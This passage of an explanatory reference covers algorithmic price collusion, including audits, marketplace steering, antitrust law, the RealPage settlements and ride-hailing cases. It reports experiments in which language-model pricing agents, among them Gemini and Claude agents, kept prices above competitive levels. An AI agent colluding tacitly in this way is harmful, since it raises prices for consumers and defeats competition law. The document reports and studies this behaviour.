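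Authorities have started to commission broader audits. The Italian competition authority combined ticket data, an independent audit of the airlines' algorithms and a large passenger survey in its inquiry into air fares between mainland Italy and the islands of Sicily and Sardinia. According to Marchisio's *The Fact-Finding Inquiry Undertaken by the Italian Competition Authority*, the inquiry pointed to potential risks of tacit collusion and price signalling between airlines.

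### Changing the market instead

An online marketplace can reward price cuts without having to prove that sellers are colluding. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer shoppers towards cheaper sellers, in theory and in simulations with Q-learning. Under the simplest rule, the marketplace shows shoppers only the cheapest offers, so a seller that undercuts its rivals gains more customers than it otherwise would.

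Shoppers lose some choice in return. In the standard two-firm market, hiding one of two equally priced products hurts buyers as much as raising both prices by 0.17. If both sellers had been charging 1.75, showing only one product would help buyers only if its price fell below about 1.58. If competition drove the price down to the sellers' cost of 1, consumer surplus with one product shown would be about 1.00, compared with 0.715 when both are shown at the competitive price.

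In the simulations, the programs could get around simple steering by taking turns to win the customers. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest found that larger gains could require a rule that takes past prices into account and favours a seller that has already cut its price and kept it low. A seller that undercuts its rival then keeps its advantage for longer, and the rival finds it harder to punish the price cut. Such a rule deliberately treats sellers unequally, and the marketplace's operator has to want lower prices. In ride-hailing, the platform usually sets the fares itself, so steering would need an independent app that compares platforms or operators.

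Garra tested three remedies on language-model agents in the two-firm market, running each remedy seven times with each of Fish and colleagues' two wordings. The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second subtracted expected damages from each firm's profit. The damages grew with the firm's accumulated overcharges and with the chance of detection, which rose with the market price. The agents did not know about the damages and saw only the lower profits. The third remedy added another seller that chose random prices centred on the old competitive price of 1.47.

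| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Position between competitive and monopoly price | Runs above the competitive price (of 7) | Average price, undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 8% | 3 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 | 1.29 |

A third product lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, so the last row uses that as its benchmark. The agents priced below it, which is good for buyers in the short run but would be hard for firms to sustain. The warning lowered prices most under the high-priced wording. Under the undercutting wording, average prices were slightly higher with the warning than without it.

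The ranking of the warning and the damages is uncertain because there were only seven runs per condition and one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The main significance tests compare the two wordings under each remedy, not one remedy with another. The damages also work more like an immediate tax on high prices than a real fine, which arrives years later, if at all. To set them, the simulated regulator has to know the competitive and monopoly prices. A real regulator that knew both would already have solved much of the problem of detecting collusion.

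### The need for an agreement

Even convincing evidence of high prices may not be enough in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It does not cover firms that merely watch and follow each other's prices, as Himes and Song (2019) explain in *Welcome to the Hotel California*. A plaintiff must show that the firms committed themselves to a common scheme. Courts can infer this from circumstantial evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, but two programs that learned separately may leave no such evidence.

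European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. In its 2016 *Eturas* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that had told travel agencies it would cap their online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Contact between competitors can therefore take place through software, but the law still requires some contact.

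*AI and collusion* (March 2026), a statement from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes four situations. Firms may use software to carry out an existing cartel, which is plainly illegal. They may pass confidential information to each other through a shared software supplier, which can be illegal even if they never speak. Each may use software that reacts predictably to the others. Finally, a more advanced system may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The CMA says the UK's ban on cartels applies to the third situation only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

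The CMA can, however, investigate a whole market and remedy the effects of coordination without deciding whether the firms had an understanding with each other. This power suits independent learning better than cartel law does, because the CMA does not have to prove that a firm broke the law. The CMA also advises firms to stress-test their prompts if they use language models, and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Garra's results suggest that prompt wording can help but may not be enough.

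In September 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) set out how EU law on dominant firms could apply to tacit coordination. They explain that several firms can hold a dominant position together by coordinating tacitly, without any agreement. The Commission looks at whether the firms can reach a common understanding, monitor each other and credibly deter price cuts, and whether competitors or customers could disrupt the arrangement. It notes that algorithms can make coordination easier, even between dissimilar firms, and may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

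The deterrence condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the European Commission does not require proof of threats or actual retaliation. The prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough, as in the textbook example at the start of this reference. But high prices that need no deterrence would fall outside the test, so it would not obviously cover Courthoud's programs, which had no access to each other's prices, or the Gemini and Claude agents that kept prices high by ceasing to react.

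Firms may also lawfully hold a dominant position together, so the authority has to prove that they abused it. The guidelines deal with firms that shut out competitors. Two ride-hailing platforms might do that by tying drivers to exclusive contracts, as Grab did in Singapore. If the platforms only charged high fares, the case would have to rest on the separate rule against excessive prices. The guidelines' section on dominance is also relevant to that rule. The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

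### Shared software and the RealPage cases

When competitors use the same pricing software, lawyers can point to each firm's contract with the supplier. American courts have long recognised "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. In a 1939 case that Himes and Song describe, a cinema operator asked eight film distributors for the same minimum ticket prices, and each knew that the others had received the same request. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from their acceptance, although the distributors' witnesses denied any agreement.

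The US Justice Department used two theories against RealPage, the rent-software company, and six large landlords. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the first theory, that the landlords allegedly agreed to share confidential data through the software. The second is that they allegedly agreed with RealPage to use a product designed to align their rents, and it doesn't require the landlords to have spoken to each other. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this software.

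Under a settlement RealPage agreed to in November 2025, its software generally may not use competitors' nonpublic data when recommending a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its existing models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.

Some terms deal with the software's design. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on how far rents can move must apply equally to increases and decreases. When a building has too little history of its own, the software can use data from another building, but it may not use the same data for two owners in the same metropolitan area. Identical inputs could push competing rents in the same direction even if neither owner saw the other's figures.

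Under the settlement, landlords can still use the same models and the same public information about rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among users of LRO, the RealPage program that relied less on confidential data, so restricting that data may not remove all of the coordination. Comparing rents before and after the settlement would help show how much the shared data mattered.

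A proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge goes further in some respects. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it would bar the company's own pricing program from using other landlords' nonpublic data, even for training, and would let the government inspect the program's code. It would also bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competing property manager to use a particular product.

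Other parts of the litigation were at different stages in late 2026. In March, a federal judge approved the government's settlement with Greystar, another large landlord (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). In June, the landlord LivCor's $7 million settlement with nine states took effect (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's review of the third quarter, reports that a federal court let a group of states continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. In the District of Columbia's separate case, two landlords agreed in September to pay $9.3 million (Brown, *D.C. Landlords to Pay $9.3 Million to Settle Rent-Price Collusion Case*, 2026). A judge has since cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the remaining claims in that case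 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Renters brought their own class action, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover rents paid from October 2018 to November 2025. If coordination added $25 a month to the rent on 4.2 million apartments throughout that time, in line with Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, renters overpaid by about $8.9 billion, and the settlements would return 4% of that before legal fees. The defendants deny wrongdoing. The court has not decided which side is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), so the payment is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

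Appeals court rulings about hotels indicate that buying the same software as a competitor is not enough by itself to establish an antitrust violation. In 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels restrained trade by separately licensing the same software. The plaintiffs did not claim that the software passed confidential information between the hotels. In July 2026, another federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster, those hotels allegedly gave current confidential data to a common platform, knew their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

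California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates shared pricing software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data, confidential or not, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that tend to rule out independent action. The definition does not cover two platforms that each use their own software.

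### Drivers who share a platform's fares

The main ride-hailing cases on price coordination concern drivers who work through the same platform. In *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), a passenger sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive. Uber treated its drivers as independent businesses, and the passenger argued that drivers who accepted the fares set by Uber's algorithm were agreeing not to compete on price. Uber replied that a conspiracy among hundreds of thousands of drivers was implausible. Judge Jed Rakoff let the case continue, reasoning that technology could make such a large conspiracy possible.

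The case never reached a trial on that question. Himes and Song describe how a clause in Uber's terms sent it to private arbitration. The arbitrator ruled for Uber in 2020, and Rakoff declined to overturn the decision. His 2016 ruling therefore established only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed, not whether a court should condemn such pricing automatically or weigh its benefits first.

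India's competition authority rejected a similar complaint in *Samir Agrawal v. ANI Technologies* (2018), which concerned Uber and its Indian competitor Ola. It found no sign that drivers had agreed to fix prices or had exchanged information through the platforms to do so, and it said that accepting an app's fare was not enough to show an agreement. The authority also noted that algorithmic fares vary from trip to trip and are sometimes lower than independent taxi drivers would charge. India's Supreme Court upheld the decision in December 2020. The complaint did not accuse Ola and Uber of coordinating with each other, so the decision doesn't settle how the law would treat coordination between their algorithms.

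Luxembourg's competition authority reached a third result in its 2018 decision on Webtaxi, a booking service that several taxi companies shared. An algorithm set one fare for each trip, and the companies could not change it. The authority found that this was price-fixing between competitors but exempted it. Webtaxi could send the nearest car from any of the companies, which reduced empty driving, shortened waits and lowered costs, and passengers shared the benefit. The authority accepted that the service needed a common fare to work, and most of the country's taxis remained outside the service.

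The results differed partly because the cases raised different legal questions. Rakoff had to decide whether the passenger's allegations were plausible, while the Indian authority had to decide whether to open an investigation. In Luxembourg, the price-fixing was clear, and the question was whether its benefits justified it.

### One app for several robotaxi fleets

The same question would arise if one app set fares for several competing robotaxi operators. Uber began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and an app could add other fleets in the same city. Each operator would be a much larger business than a single driver and could easily set its own fares. If each accepted the app's fares knowing that its rivals had done the same, a court might infer an agreement more easily than in *Meyer*, especially if the operators also gave the app confidential data about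 their cars and costs.

The operators could cite Webtaxi to argue that riders benefit when one app sends the nearest car, but they could share cars without setting fares jointly. In Rosaia's simulation of New York, riders did better when the platforms shared drivers and competed on fares than when they merged. An app could show each operator's fare and waiting time and let the rider choose. It could also steer riders towards cheaper operators, as Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest suggest for online marketplaces. To rely on an exemption like Webtaxi's, the operators would have to explain why the service could not work with separate fares.

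The app's size would also matter. Luxembourg's authority relied on the competition that remained outside Webtaxi. An app that priced nearly every robotaxi in a city would leave riders with only ordinary ride-hailing, their own cars or the bus as alternatives. In California, such an app might also raise the question of coercion if it forced operators to accept its fares to reach riders.

The answer could depend on the contracts between the app and the operators. If the app leases the cars, pays each operator a fixed amount and sells the rides itself, it is the only firm setting fares for riders. The operators can still compete over what they charge the app for their cars. The legal question then shifts towards merger control and the rules on dominant firms.
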